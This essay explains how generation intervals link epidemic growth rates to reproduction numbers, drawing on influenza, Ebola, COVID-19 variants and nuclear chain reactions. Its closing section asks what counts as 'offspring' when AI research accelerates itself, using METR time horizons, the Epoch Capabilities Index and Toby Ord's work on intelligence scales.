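For the 1918 influenza, the lower limit is 1.73 and the upper limit is 1.77, so the shape of the generation interval can change the reproduction number very little, provided that the growth rate, mean and standard deviation are right. For hepatitis C, if the standard deviation is as large as the mean, the limits are 1.96 and 6.82, so knowing the mean and variance still leaves a wide range of possible reproduction numbers.

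### Fast and slow offspring

Dushoff, also an author of the 2019 paper, would not expect the gamma formula to work for syphilis or the sexual transmission of Ebola. Ebola survivors can pass on the virus through sex months after they recover, whereas most patients infect others within a few weeks. A few very late infections can greatly change the mean and variance but provide little information about the rest of the distribution.

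Dushoff gives another example from Ebola, which people can catch from patients and from bodies at funerals. In models that include transmission after death, an R₀ of 1.5, 2.0 or 2.5 can produce the same early case curve, depending on how much transmission happens after death. A larger share of transmission after death implies a higher R₀, a larger epidemic and more benefit from safe burials.

Nuclear reactors provide an extreme case. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, it releases new neutrons, some of which split further nuclei. The reproduction number of this chain reaction is the multiplication factor k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. The Nuclear Museum gives a k of 1.0006 for Chicago Pile-1, the first reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi and his colleagues started in December 1942. According to Atomic Archive's *The Curve is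 Exponential*, the group watched the pile run for 28 minutes after Fermi announced that the reaction was self-sustaining.

Nearly all the neutrons from a fission are prompt, meaning they appear at once, and they cause the next fission within about a thousandth of a second in a graphite pile. In uranium-235, about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons come later, from fragments of the nucleus that decay after 13 seconds on average. (These are round textbook values, not measurements on Fermi's pile.) If all neutrons were prompt, a k of 1.0006 would mean growth of 0.6 per second. The reaction would double every 1.2 seconds, or 52 times a minute, which is too fast for anyone to have stood by for 28 minutes.

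With delayed neutrons, the Euler–Lotka equation has two parts:

1/k = 0.9935 × (average prompt discount) + 0.0065 × (average delayed discount)

If the delays follow an exponential distribution, a k of 1.0006 gives r = 0.0077 per second. The prompt discount is almost 1 and the delayed discount is 0.91, so their weighted average is 0.9994, the reciprocal of k. The reaction doubles every 90 seconds. The delayed neutrons, fewer than one in 150, slow the growth by a factor of nearly 80.

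Now suppose that a physicist sees the reaction double every 90 seconds and infers k from the prompt-neutron time alone. She multiplies the growth rate, 0.0077 per second, by 0.001 seconds and gets k − 1 = 0.0000077, when the true value is 0.0006. She is right that the reaction is growing, but her estimate of k − 1 is 78 times too small. Using the mean interval over all neutrons, 0.086 seconds, gives k − 1 = 0.00066, which is about 10 per cent too high. The error is small because the reaction grows so little in one mean interval that the shape of the distribution hardly matters.

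The mean interval no longer gives the right k when the reaction speeds up. At a k of 1.01, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction, and it doubles about every 0.2 seconds. Multiplying this growth rate by the mean interval would give a k of about 1.3. A rise in k of less than one per cent has cut the doubling time from 90 seconds to 0.2 seconds, because the delayed neutrons now arrive too late to make a difference. In Dushoff's terms, the effective generation time, which is the single interval T that makes exp(rT) equal the right R, can change a lot with the growth rate.

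Very late infections therefore barely affect the growth rate of a fast-growing epidemic. If each case infects 1.5 people after three days and one more after ten years, cases double every 5.1 days, just as they would without the late infections. An epidemiologist who followed patients for a month would conclude that R was 1.5, when it is 2.5. If officials then cut all transmission by 40 per cent, each case would infect 0.9 people after three days and 0.6 after ten years. Cases would fall at first, but R would still be 1.5, and in the long run the epidemic would grow again, doubling about every four years.

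## Measuring the generation interval while an epidemic grows

Health workers seldom follow patients to see whom they infect. They usually start with someone who has just fallen ill and ask who infected that person, and when. While an epidemic is growing, this produces generation intervals that are too short on average. Using these intervals in the Euler–Lotka equation gives an R that is too low.

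### Why traced intervals look short

In the worked example, each case infects one person after two days and another after four, so R is 2 and the mean interval is three days. On day 12 there are 1,300 new cases. Each of the 800 people who caught the disease on day 10 infected one of them, as did each of the 500 who caught it on day 8. A contact tracer who interviews all 1,300 patients finds that 62 per cent of the intervals lasted two days and 38 per cent four, for a mean of 2.8 days. The patients remember correctly and the tracer misses nobody, so the mean is below three days only because more people caught the disease two days earlier than four days earlier. Using these intervals and the true growth rate of 0.241 per day, the tracer estimates R to be 1.89.

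Epidemiologists call an interval traced from a patient back to the infector a backward interval, and one followed from an infector to the people they infect a forward interval. During steady growth, the renewal equation gives the share of today's new cases whose infectors caught the disease a days ago, which is also the share of backward intervals with length a:

f(a) = R exp(−ra) g(a)

These shares add up to one by the Euler–Lotka equation. Britton and Scalia Tomba (2018), in *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, work out the result for a gamma distribution with shape α and rate parameter λ, whose mean is α/λ. The backward intervals also follow a gamma distribution with shape α, but with rate parameter λ + r, so their mean falls to α/(λ + r).

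For the 1918 influenza, the generation interval has a mean of 2.85 days and a standard deviation of 0.93 days, so the gamma rate parameter λ is 3.30 per day. At a growth rate of 0.20 per day, the backward intervals have a rate parameter of 3.50 per day and a mean of 2.69 days. Using the backward intervals in the gamma formula gives an R of 1.69 instead of 1.74.

The error is small because influenza intervals vary little. If the intervals instead follow an exponential distribution, backward tracing shortens their mean by a factor of R, and the inferred reproduction number is 2 − 1/R. This gives 1.75 for a disease with an R of 4, and it stays below 2 however contagious the disease is.

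In a shrinking epidemic, infectors who caught the disease earlier outnumber those who caught it recently, so intervals measured backward from infectee to infector are too long. The inferred R is still too low, because when the growth rate is negative, a longer interval pushes R further below one. Backward tracing therefore makes a growing epidemic look easier to stop than it is, and a shrinking one look more firmly under control than it is.

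If r is known, dividing the backward distribution by exp(−ra) corrects the error and restores the shape of g(a), so R is the average of exp(ra) over the backward intervals. In the worked example that average is 0.618 × 1.618 + 0.382 × 2.618, which is 2. For a gamma distribution, the correction only requires subtracting r from the fitted rate parameter. But it gives the most weight to long intervals, which tracers see least often. At a growth rate of 0.20 per day, an interval of 20 days counts 55 times as much as one close to zero, so a few patients who name the wrong infector can distort the estimate.

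Researchers can also choose people who caught the disease at about the same time and record everyone they infect. This gives forward intervals if the researchers keep recording until nobody in the group is infectious. If they stop earlier, they miss the late infections, and the measured intervals are again too short on average.

### What the errors add up to for Ebola

Britton and Scalia Tomba estimate the bias for an outbreak like the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, using approximate published values rather than the raw data. In their example, generation intervals have a mean of 15 days and a standard deviation of 8.7 days, R is 1.7, and cases double about every 18 days. Backward tracing reduces the mean to 12.6 days and the inferred R to 1.57. Someone who already knew R, perhaps from an earlier outbreak, and used the shortened intervals to calculate the growth rate r would overestimate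 it by 19 per cent.

The bias is larger when other common errors occur as well.

| Source of error | Effect on R, if r is known | Effect on r, if R is known |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing backwards | 8% too low | 19% too high |
| Using serial intervals | under 1% too low | under 1% too high |
| Keeping only patients with one possible infector | 12% too low | 36% too high |
| All three | 20% too low | 62% too high |

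The largest error comes from trying to use only reliable data by leaving out patients who had met more than one person who might have infected them. About three quarters of the traced Ebola patients fell into this group. Someone who takes three weeks to fall ill has more time to meet a second infectious person than someone who falls ill after five days, so the patients who remain tend to have short incubation periods (the time between infection and symptoms). In the Ebola example, this reduces the mean generation interval from 15.3 days to 12. Britton and Scalia Tomba recommend keeping all the patients and weighting each possible exposure by its probability, which gave nearly unbiased results in their simulations when they assumed the right kind of distribution.

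An error of 20 per cent would turn an R of 1.7 into 1.36. Health officials would then plan to immunize 26 per cent of the population instead of the 41 per cent needed. The combined figure assumes that the three errors are independent, and depending on the method the total could be nearer 10 per cent.

### From infections to symptoms

Most studies measure serial intervals instead of generation intervals. Suppose Ana catches a virus on Monday, infects her brother on Thursday and falls ill on Saturday, and her brother falls ill on Sunday. The generation interval, from her infection to his, is three days, and the serial interval, from her first symptoms to his, is one day. In general, the serial interval is the generation interval plus the incubation period of the person infected, minus the infector's incubation period.

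For a long time epidemiologists concluded from this that serial and generation intervals have the same mean, because the two incubation periods cancel on average. They also expected serial intervals to vary more, since both incubation periods add variation. The previous section showed that more variable intervals give a lower R. In the Ebola example, R comes out about 5 per cent too low if the standard deviation used is one and a half times the true value, and about 10 per cent too low if it is twice the true value. The actual effect of using serial intervals for Ebola was tiny, because patients become infectious at about the time their symptoms begin.

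Park, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Forward-looking serial intervals correctly link epidemic growth to reproduction numbers*, showed that the incubation periods don't cancel while cases are growing. During growth, most infections are recent, so the people who fall ill today include more with short incubation periods than usual. The people they go on to infect have ordinary incubation periods. Serial intervals counted forward from the infectors' symptoms are therefore longer on average than the ordinary argument predicts, and the extra length raises the estimate of R by exactly as much as the extra variation lowers it.

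The proof is short if everyone who catches the disease develops symptoms. Write G for the generation interval, s₁ for the infector's incubation period and s₂ for that of the person infected. The discount for a serial interval is

exp(−r(G + s₂ − s₁)) = exp(−rG) × exp(−rs₂) × exp(rs₁)

Among infectors who fall ill on the same day, the usual probability of an incubation period s₁ is multiplied by a factor proportional to exp(−rs₁), for the same reason that long backward intervals are rare. This factor cancels exp(rs₁), leaving the average of exp(−rG) times the average of exp(−rs₂), divided by the average of exp(−rs₁) so that the weights add up to one. The last two averages are equal because both incubation periods follow the same distribution, so the result is the average of exp(−rG), which is 1/R. The argument holds even if the infector's incubation period and generation interval are dependent,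 and even if people infect others before they feel ill.

Without the weighting, the average discount is too large, which makes R too low. Park and colleagues use incubation periods for COVID-19 with a mean of 5.5 days and a standard deviation of 2.4 days. If these follow a gamma distribution and are unrelated to the generation intervals, using unweighted serial intervals at a growth rate of 0.20 per day makes R about a fifth too low.

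Park and colleagues reanalysed 468 transmissions that Chinese health authorities outside Hubei, the province where the pandemic began, had reported between 21 January and 8 February 2020. Du and colleagues had pooled these pairs and found a mean serial interval of 3.96 days and an R₀ of 1.32. Park and colleagues grouped the pairs by the date on which the infector fell ill and found that the mean interval shortened over time. They concluded that the pooled estimate of R₀ was too low by a factor of 2.0 to 2.6, which would put the true value between about 2.6 and 3.4. Stopping the epidemic would have required preventing about a quarter of all transmission if R₀ were 1.32, but 62 to 71 per cent at the corrected values.

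Some of the apparent shortening comes from the end date of the data. Someone who fell ill on 5 February can only appear in the data as the infector of people who fell ill within the next three days. Park and colleagues therefore suggest starting with the earliest infectors and gradually adding later ones. The estimate should stay level while the epidemic grows exponentially and fall soon afterwards, and the level part is the one to use. Waiting until the epidemic ends and pooling all the serial intervals doesn't solve the problem, since this still gave too low an R₀ in their simulations.

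### Control measures change the interval

In *Serial interval of SARS-CoV-2 was shortened over time by nonpharmaceutical interventions*, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2020) had enough Chinese cases from early 2020 to see the serial interval change within weeks. They included data from outside Hubei and grouped 677 transmission pairs by when the infector fell ill.

| Infector fell ill | Mean serial interval |
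|---|---|
| 9 to 22 January | 7.8 days |
| 23 to 29 January | 5.1 days |
| 30 January to 13 February | 2.6 days |

In these weeks Chinese cities began isolating patients much sooner. Pairs in which the infector was isolated faster than the median had a mean serial interval of 3.3 days, and the other pairs had a mean of 6.8 days. Ali and colleagues estimate that isolating someone one day earlier shortens the mean serial interval by 0.7 days. *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 before and after symptom onset*, which pools several Chinese data sets, reports that a larger share of the remaining transmission took place before the infector had symptoms after the measures began. This is probably because isolation prevented the later infections.

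Slower growth must also explain part of the change. As growth slows, the infectors who fall ill on a given day have longer incubation periods on average, which shortens forward serial intervals even if nobody behaves differently. With the incubation periods that Park and colleagues use, a change from growth of 0.20 per day to decline of 0.10 per day would shorten the mean forward serial interval by about 1.6 days, if incubation periods and generation intervals are independent. The observed drop was 5.2 days, so slower growth is unlikely to account for most of it.

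Some preventive measures reduce R without changing the generation interval. Favero, Scalia Tomba and Britton (2022), in *Modelling preventive measures and their effect on generation times in emerging epidemics*, show that if people cut all their contacts by the same share, or everyone wears a mask, infections fall by the same proportion at every stage of the illness, so g(a) stays the same. Vaccination has the same effect if it makes people less infectious without changing when they are infectious. Isolation, screening and contact tracing mostly prevent infections late in the illness, so they reduce R and shorten the interval.

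In the simplest case, health workers isolate infectious people at a constant rate of d per day. The chance that an infectious person is still in circulation a days after infection is then multiplied by exp(−da), and a gamma distribution of generation intervals with rate parameter λ becomes one with rate parameter λ + d. Faster growth has the same effect on backward intervals. Contact tracers who see shorter intervals therefore can't tell from the intervals alone whether health workers are isolating people sooner or the epidemic is growing faster.

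Favero and colleagues calculate the error caused by an outdated generation interval in a model that resembles COVID-19. Without any measures, cases grow at 0.23 per day, the mean generation interval is 7.38 days and R is 3.98. When the authorities isolate people with symptoms, test 1 per cent of the population at random each day and trace 70 per cent of contacts, growth slows to 0.09 per day, the mean interval falls to 6.17 days and R falls to 1.67. An epidemiologist who still used the 7.38-day interval would estimate R at 1.84 and conclude that the authorities must prevent a further 46 per cent of transmission to stop growth, when 40 per cent would be enough.

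Conversely, many countries with milder measures risked underestimating R by using generation intervals from China, where strict isolation had made the intervals short. Either error shrinks as r approaches zero, because R is then close to one whatever the interval.

### More infections or faster ones?

Suppose cases of an old variant grow at a rate of 0.05 per day and cases of a new one at 0.15. If every generation interval lasts five days, R is 1.28 for the old variant and 2.12 for the new one, so each case of the new variant infects 65 per cent more people. But if the new variant's interval is only 1.67 days, both variants have an R of 1.28. The case counts are consistent with either explanation and with any mixture of the two.

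A shorter generation interval can't fully explain one variant's faster growth if its cases are rising while another variant's are falling. Imported cases aside, the first variant has an R above one and the second has an R below one, and only the size of the difference depends on the interval. This happened in Britain in May 2021, when the Delta variant was replacing Alpha. Dagpunar (2021), a contribution to a Royal Statistical Society meeting, calculated Delta's advantage for six published estimates of the generation interval.

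| Mean interval in days (standard deviation) | R for Alpha | R for Delta | Delta's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.01 (0.74) | 0.82 | 1.17 | 43% |
| 3.78 (0.91) | 0.79 | 1.23 | 56% |
| 3.95 (1.51) | 0.79 | 1.25 | 59% |
| 4.91 (2.97) | 0.76 | 1.34 | 76% |
| 5.20 (1.72) | 0.75 | 1.37 | 83% |
| 6.78 (3.93) | 0.70 | 1.51 | 115% |

In every row, Delta was growing and Alpha wasn't. But the first and last rows differ greatly on how much stricter the rules had to be to control Delta.

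Each row also assumes that the two variants have the same interval. If Alpha's mean was 5.20 days and Delta's 3.78, Delta's advantage falls from 83 per cent to 64 per cent. Contact tracing in the Italian province of Reggio Emilia did not settle whether Delta's interval was shorter. *Estimation of the incubation period and generation time of SARS-CoV-2* puts the mean intrinsic generation time at 7.12 days for Alpha and 6.52 days for Delta, with wide and overlapping margins of error. The intrinsic generation time is the interval that would occur if infected people always met people who could still catch the disease. The serial intervals within households were much shorter and in the reverse order, at 2.43 days for Alpha and 2.74 for Delta. A household soon runs out of people to infect, which cuts off late transmission. If cases double every week and every interval is the same length, an interval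 of 2.43 days gives an R of 1.27 and one of 7.12 days gives 2.02.

### Delta and Omicron in the Netherlands

Dutch epidemiologists compared Omicron with Delta as Omicron spread through the Netherlands in December 2021. Their paper, *Shorter serial intervals in SARS-CoV-2 cases with Omicron BA.1 variant*, reports a mean incubation period of 3.2 days for Omicron and 4.4 days for Delta, and somewhat shorter serial intervals for Omicron. It suggests that these differences partly explain Omicron's rapid growth.

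But Omicron cases were growing at about 0.15 per day while Delta cases were shrinking at about 0.05 per day. The Dutch researchers estimated incubation periods from people who had already fallen ill, so the Omicron patients were more likely than the Delta patients to have caught the virus recently.

Subtracting the growth rate from the rate parameter of a gamma distribution, as for backward generation intervals, gives a rough correction. With the reported means and the standard deviations of 2.2 days for Omicron and 2.5 for Delta, the corrected mean incubation period is 4.1 days for both variants. A reanalysis of the Dutch data with a different distribution gave 4.2 days for Omicron and 4.1 for Delta. The apparent difference of more than a day arose almost entirely because Omicron was growing while Delta was declining.

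The generation intervals differed after correction. Within households, the mean was 3.0 days for Omicron and 3.8 for Delta, and the margins of error didn't overlap. Between households, it was 2.9 and 3.5 days, with more uncertainty. With these intervals, the reanalysis found that Omicron's R was about 2.1 times Delta's in the second half of December. Using Delta's interval for both variants would have given a ratio of 2.4.

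The shorter interval may not be a property of the virus. Until 23 December, Dutch rules required longer isolation and quarantine for Omicron than for Delta, which would prevent late infections. Omicron may also have infected the people around each patient so quickly that few were left to infect later. A shorter incubation period would be a less likely explanation even if the uncorrected difference had been real. In the simulations of *Detecting changes in generation and serial intervals under varying pathogen biology*, a variant's incubation period had to be 1.6 days shorter to make its generation interval one day shorter. The corrected figure for Omicron also depends on an assumption about how closely incubation periods and generation intervals are related. Varying that assumption over a plausible range moved the mean household interval between 2.7 and 3.1 days.

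### Reporting growth instead of R

Dagpunar argues that if isolation and tracing keep changing the generation interval, epidemiologists should prefer to report r, which they can measure without knowing the interval. Reporting r also makes variants easier to compare. Suppose two variants have the same R, but one has a generation interval of three days and the other of six. While R is above one, the variant with the shorter interval makes up a growing share of cases. If a lockdown brings both reproduction numbers down to 0.8, cases of that variant decline at a rate of 0.074 per day and cases of the other at 0.037, so the other variant's share grows instead. The ratio of their reproduction numbers stays at one throughout, so epidemiologists couldn't predict this change from it. But officials can't work out from r alone what share of transmission they have to prevent.

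*Angular reproduction numbers improve estimates of transmissibility* (Parag, Cowling and Lambert, 2023) proposes a measure that lies between the two. The angular reproduction number, written Ω, divides a day's new infections by the root mean square of infections over a fixed window of δ days, where R would use an average weighted by g(a). Calculating Ω therefore doesn't require the generation interval. The name refers to the angle between two vectors, the recent daily counts and the generation interval probabilities. Ω equals R times a factor that depends on this angle. A change in the generation interval changes the angle, so Ω responds to changes in the interval as well as in R.

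While growth is steady,

Ω² = 2δr / (1 − exp(−2δr))

so Ω is above one exactly when r is above zero, and the variant that grows faster always has the higher Ω. Like R, Ω has no units. Its size depends on the window, however. If cases double every six days, Ω is 1.60 for a window of 10 days and 2.16 for one of 20 days, so it means little unless the window is stated. Parag and colleagues set the window to about twice the mean generation interval, which still requires a rough idea of the interval.

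In simulated epidemics of Ebola and COVID-19 in which the generation interval changed over time, estimates of R that assumed the original interval were badly off and had misleadingly narrow margins of error, while Ω followed the changes in transmission. On the Chinese data from early 2020, Ω moved much like an R calculated with the changing serial intervals, though it was lower at the start.

Parag and colleagues also suggest that 1 − 1/Ω approximates the share of people who must be immune to stop an epidemic. This is hard to accept, because Ω contains no more information about the generation interval than r does. With a 20-day window, every epidemic that doubles every six days has an Ω of 2.16, which implies a share of 54 per cent. The true share ranges from 29 per cent for a generation interval of three days to 82 per cent for one of fifteen days. Ω reliably shows whether an epidemic is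 growing, but officials still need the generation interval to decide how much transmission to prevent.

A wrong interval does little harm to short-term forecasts. Parag and colleagues simulated 200 epidemics and predicted each day's infections from the days before. The predictions were about equally good whether they used the correct interval, an outdated one or Ω. In Britton and Scalia Tomba's Ebola simulations, the inferred R averaged 1.57 and never reached the true value of 1.7 in a thousand runs, yet forecasts six weeks ahead were mostly within about 12 per cent of the actual number of cases. A forecaster who uses too short an interval gets too low an R but also assumes that the next infections will come sooner, and the two errors nearly cancel. They no longer cancel when someone combines the R from one study with the interval from another.

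## The unit of offspring: what is counted when AI research feeds on itself

Every calculation so far began with a count of cases, each with a single infector. To use the renewal equation for AI research, we have to count something other than infections. The candidates are whole models, copies of a model working as researchers, improvements to algorithms, and gains on a capability score.

### Models, copies and improvements

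Models are easy to count, but the count is a poor measure of progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found three unreleased models at Anthropic that finished training between July and October 2026. Suppose that each model helped to build only the next. Each then has one offspring, so R is 1, whether each model is ten times as capable as the last or no better at all. If the company trained two small models instead of one large one, R would double without any extra progress.

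Models also have several parents. One model may write the training code for a new one while another generates its practice problems and human researchers choose the design. Epidemiologists can divide a case among its possible infectors by probability, because only one of them infected the patient, but the contributors to a model may all be indispensable. If the new model needed both the code and the human design to exist, there is a case for giving each full credit, which counts the same model as offspring twice.

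Economists can divide credit for research among its inputs according to what a company spends on each. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company buys its research inputs at the lowest cost, and doubling every input doubles its research effort, then one per cent more of an input raises effort by one per cent times that input's share of spending. AI systems that account for a fifth of research spending would therefore count as one fifth of a parent, since one per cent more of them would raise effort by 0.2 per cent. But Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what companies spend on running their own models for research, and the share can change fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

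A company can also run many copies of one model and give each a research task. We can count the copies, but each leads to more copies only indirectly, by finding a way to run the model with less compute so that the company can run more copies on the same chips. Copies also don't add up as infected people do, because a thousand copies that can each do an hour's work aren't equivalent to one that can do a thousand-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems is not a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them side by side. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals the next problem.

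An improvement to an algorithm could plausibly have parents and children, but what counts as a single improvement is arbitrary. A change that cuts the compute needed for training by 10 per cent counts as one improvement if a team introduces it all at once and as two if the team introduces it in two steps. Counting doublings of efficiency instead of discoveries avoids this problem, because a doubling counts once however many steps it takes.

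Unlike an infection, an algorithm can stay in use indefinitely. Suppose that each improvement leads to 0.1 further improvements a month for as long as people use it. If companies retire algorithms after two years, R is 2.4 and the number of new improvements per month doubles every 7.9 months. If they retire them after five years, R is 6 and the doubling time is 6.9 months. If they never retire them, R is infinite and the doubling time is still 6.9 months. The growth rate hardly changes, so we can infer very little from it about how many offspring an improvement has in total.

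The remaining candidate for the unit of offspring is a gain on a capability score. These gains have the same tangled parentage as models, but researchers plot them when estimating how fast AI is improving, so a growth rate for the Euler–Lotka equation would most likely come from them.

### Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's time horizon measures the length of task an AI system can complete. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system six times on each task and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the human completion time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure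 and found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The estimated doubling time depends on the period and the tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it estimated 196 days for the data since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The old set gave 109 days since 2024, so changing about a third of the tasks made progress look a fifth faster. If an improvement takes six months to cause further improvements, a doubling time of 109 days gives an R of 3.2 and one of 89 days gives 4.1. Later estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

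Recent values are uncertain because the best systems can now do most of the tasks. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, growing from 5 to 66 hours would take more than a year.

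METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

Even well-measured horizons don't consist of equal units. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed at another third. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The paper found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, so going from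 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains, or 3.3 doublings.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains it, estimates that the best score has risen roughly linearly since 2024, by about 14 to 15 points a year. Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

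The newest evidence for a bend in that line is METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is based on Anthropic's own version of the index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two caveats from METR: the index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace, so the case for acceleration depends on unreleased models.

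### One trend, many reproduction numbers

If the horizon doubles three times a year while the index gains 15 points, one doubling of the horizon corresponds to about five points. The two measures then track roughly the same progress, but the horizon grows exponentially and the index linearly, so they give very different reproduction numbers.

If the generation interval is fixed at six months, R is exp(rT), the factor by which the measure grows in half a year. A horizon that doubles every four months gives an R of 2.83. The square root of the horizon ranks every system in the same order, but it doubles only every eight months and gives an R of 1.68. An index that stands at 150 and gains 15 points a year grows by a factor of 1.05 in six months. When the index reaches 300, the factor will be 1.025, and it will keep falling towards 1.

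One can also convert the index into computing power using Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that it rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). A gain of 15 points a year then corresponds to a tenfold increase in compute each year, which gives an R of 3.2. In their own calculations, they define capability as the exponential of the index, which gives an R of about 1,800.

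| Measure of progress | Growth | Implied R, six-month interval | Share of offspring to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI score, starting at 150 | 15 points a year | 1.05 | 5% |
| Square root of the time horizon | doubles every 8 months | 1.68 | 41% |
| Time horizon | doubles every 4 months | 2.83 | 65% |
| Compute equivalent to the ECI gain | tenfold a year | 3.2 | 68% |
| Exponential of the ECI score | 3.3 million-fold a year | 1,800 | 99.9% |

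If these were real reproduction numbers, the last column would give the share of further improvements a regulator would have to prevent to stop the growth.

A constant factor, by contrast, does not change r. Horizons measured in hours give the same r as horizons measured in minutes, and case counts give the same r when laboratories miss a fixed share of infections. ErnestScribbler (2026) estimates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. For a doubling time of four months, an error of 10 per cent would put R between about 2.6 and 3.2.

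Raising a measure to a power p multiplies r by p, so exp(rT) becomes exp(prT). A fixed-interval R of 2.83 becomes 2.83 to the power p, which can be any number above 1. Taking a logarithm instead turns exponential growth into linear growth, so r is no longer constant and the Euler–Lotka equation no longer applies. The growth factor then also depends on the unit of time. The base-2 logarithm of a 16-hour horizon is 4 in hours and 9.9 in minutes. Six months add 1.5 to either number, a growth factor of 1.38 in the first case and 1.15 in the second.

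Epidemiologists have a reason to count infected people rather than use, say, the square root of the count, because only the plain count adds up in the way the renewal equation assumes. Two separate outbreaks of 100 people make one outbreak of 200, which causes twice as many new cases as either alone. In square roots, 10 and 10 would have to make 14.1. Time horizons don't add up this way, because two systems with a one-hour horizon don't combine into one with a two-hour horizon. Index points have no obvious meaning as things to add together.

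Some quantities do not depend on the scale used to measure capability. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of the feedback loop by multiplying the elasticities around it, including the response of capability to more efficient algorithms and the response of research effort to capability. Any change in the capability scale raises one of these and lowers the other by the same factor. In their example, research productivity rose by at most about 9 per cent per index point, and capability rises by 6.5 points per unit of (logarithmic) efficiency, so the loop strength is at most about 0.09 × 6.5, or 0.6. If every score were ten times larger, it would be 0.009 × 65, which is the same.

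Loop strength measures something different from R. A loop strength above one means that growth speeds up. In an epidemic with plenty of people left to infect, the corresponding elasticity is exactly one whatever R is, because twice as many infected people cause twice as many infections. Such an epidemic with an R of 5 grows fast, but its growth rate stays constant.

### Is there a right scale for intelligence?

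The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026) that there is no agreed scale of intelligence that could settle which unit to use. People disagree about what intelligence is. Many AI researchers average over benchmarks, while the computer scientist François Chollet thinks that what matters is how efficiently a system learns new skills. Ord points out that even if everybody agreed on how to rank all AI systems from least to most intelligent, the ranking would not determine which numbers to attach to them.

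Ord uses the example of chess programs, whose Elo scores have risen roughly along a straight line. Some papers contrast this steady progress with exponential progress elsewhere. But an Elo score is the logarithm of a player's underlying strength, where strength is defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Measured by strength, chess programs have improved exponentially. A gain of 400 points multiplies strength by ten, so if a program rated 3,000 gains 50 points a year, its Elo score grows by a factor of 1.008 in six months and its strength by a factor of 1.15. Ord thinks it is unclear which description is better.

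Ord still finds one conclusion about growth that can hold across different measures of intelligence. It concerns singularities, meaning growth so fast that a quantity passes every finite level before some fixed date. If a measure of intelligence does this, its logarithm does too, by the same date, because the logarithm of a number that grows without limit also grows without limit. Ord calls two measures similar if neither can grow without limit unless the other does, and shows that similar measures always agree on whether there is a singularity.

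His reply doesn't settle the size of R, because the horizon and its square root are similar in Ord's sense but give R values of 2.83 and 1.68. On both scales r is positive, so R is above 1, but any steady improvement would give that result, even if human researchers had done all the work.

Ord shows that if each trip around the feedback loop produces a finite gain, a singularity requires the trips to shorten quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. The Euler–Lotka equation assumes that the distribution of generation intervals stays the same. A singularity is the one property of growth that survives a change of scale, but the equation doesn't describe growth that reaches one. Ord also finds that whether growth is faster than exponential often depends on the measure, and the equation gives R only when growth is exponential.

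Two measures of the same system can also grow differently. If failures strike at random, a system that fails on average once in ten hours gets through an hour's work 90 per cent of the time, one that fails once in 100 hours 99 per cent, and one that fails once in 1,000 hours 99.9 per cent. The average time between failures can go to infinity while the success rate rises only to 100 per cent. Ord considers METR's time horizon to be somewhat like the time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean that a system does the kinds of tasks in METR's set perfectly, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

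Measures that supposedly track the same ability can also grow at different speeds. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the length of real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the METR trend predicted. Inferring R from work inside the company would therefore give a lower number than inferring it from benchmarks, even with the same generation interval and definition of task length.

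Burtsev's reproduction number for AI research also needs a capability coordinate, so it requires choosing a scale. The number is easiest to defend when the units counted can do the same job as one another, and the researcher is the best candidate for such a unit.

### Counting researchers instead

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a system needs to reach a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues offer a simple version, the training time needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2, which fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If a model needs half as much compute to do the same work, a company can run twice as many copies on the same chips, and those copies can work on the next improvement. In Ord's summary, AI labour is compute multiplied by efficiency. Its unit is the researcher-equivalent, the amount of AI labour that does the work of one human researcher.

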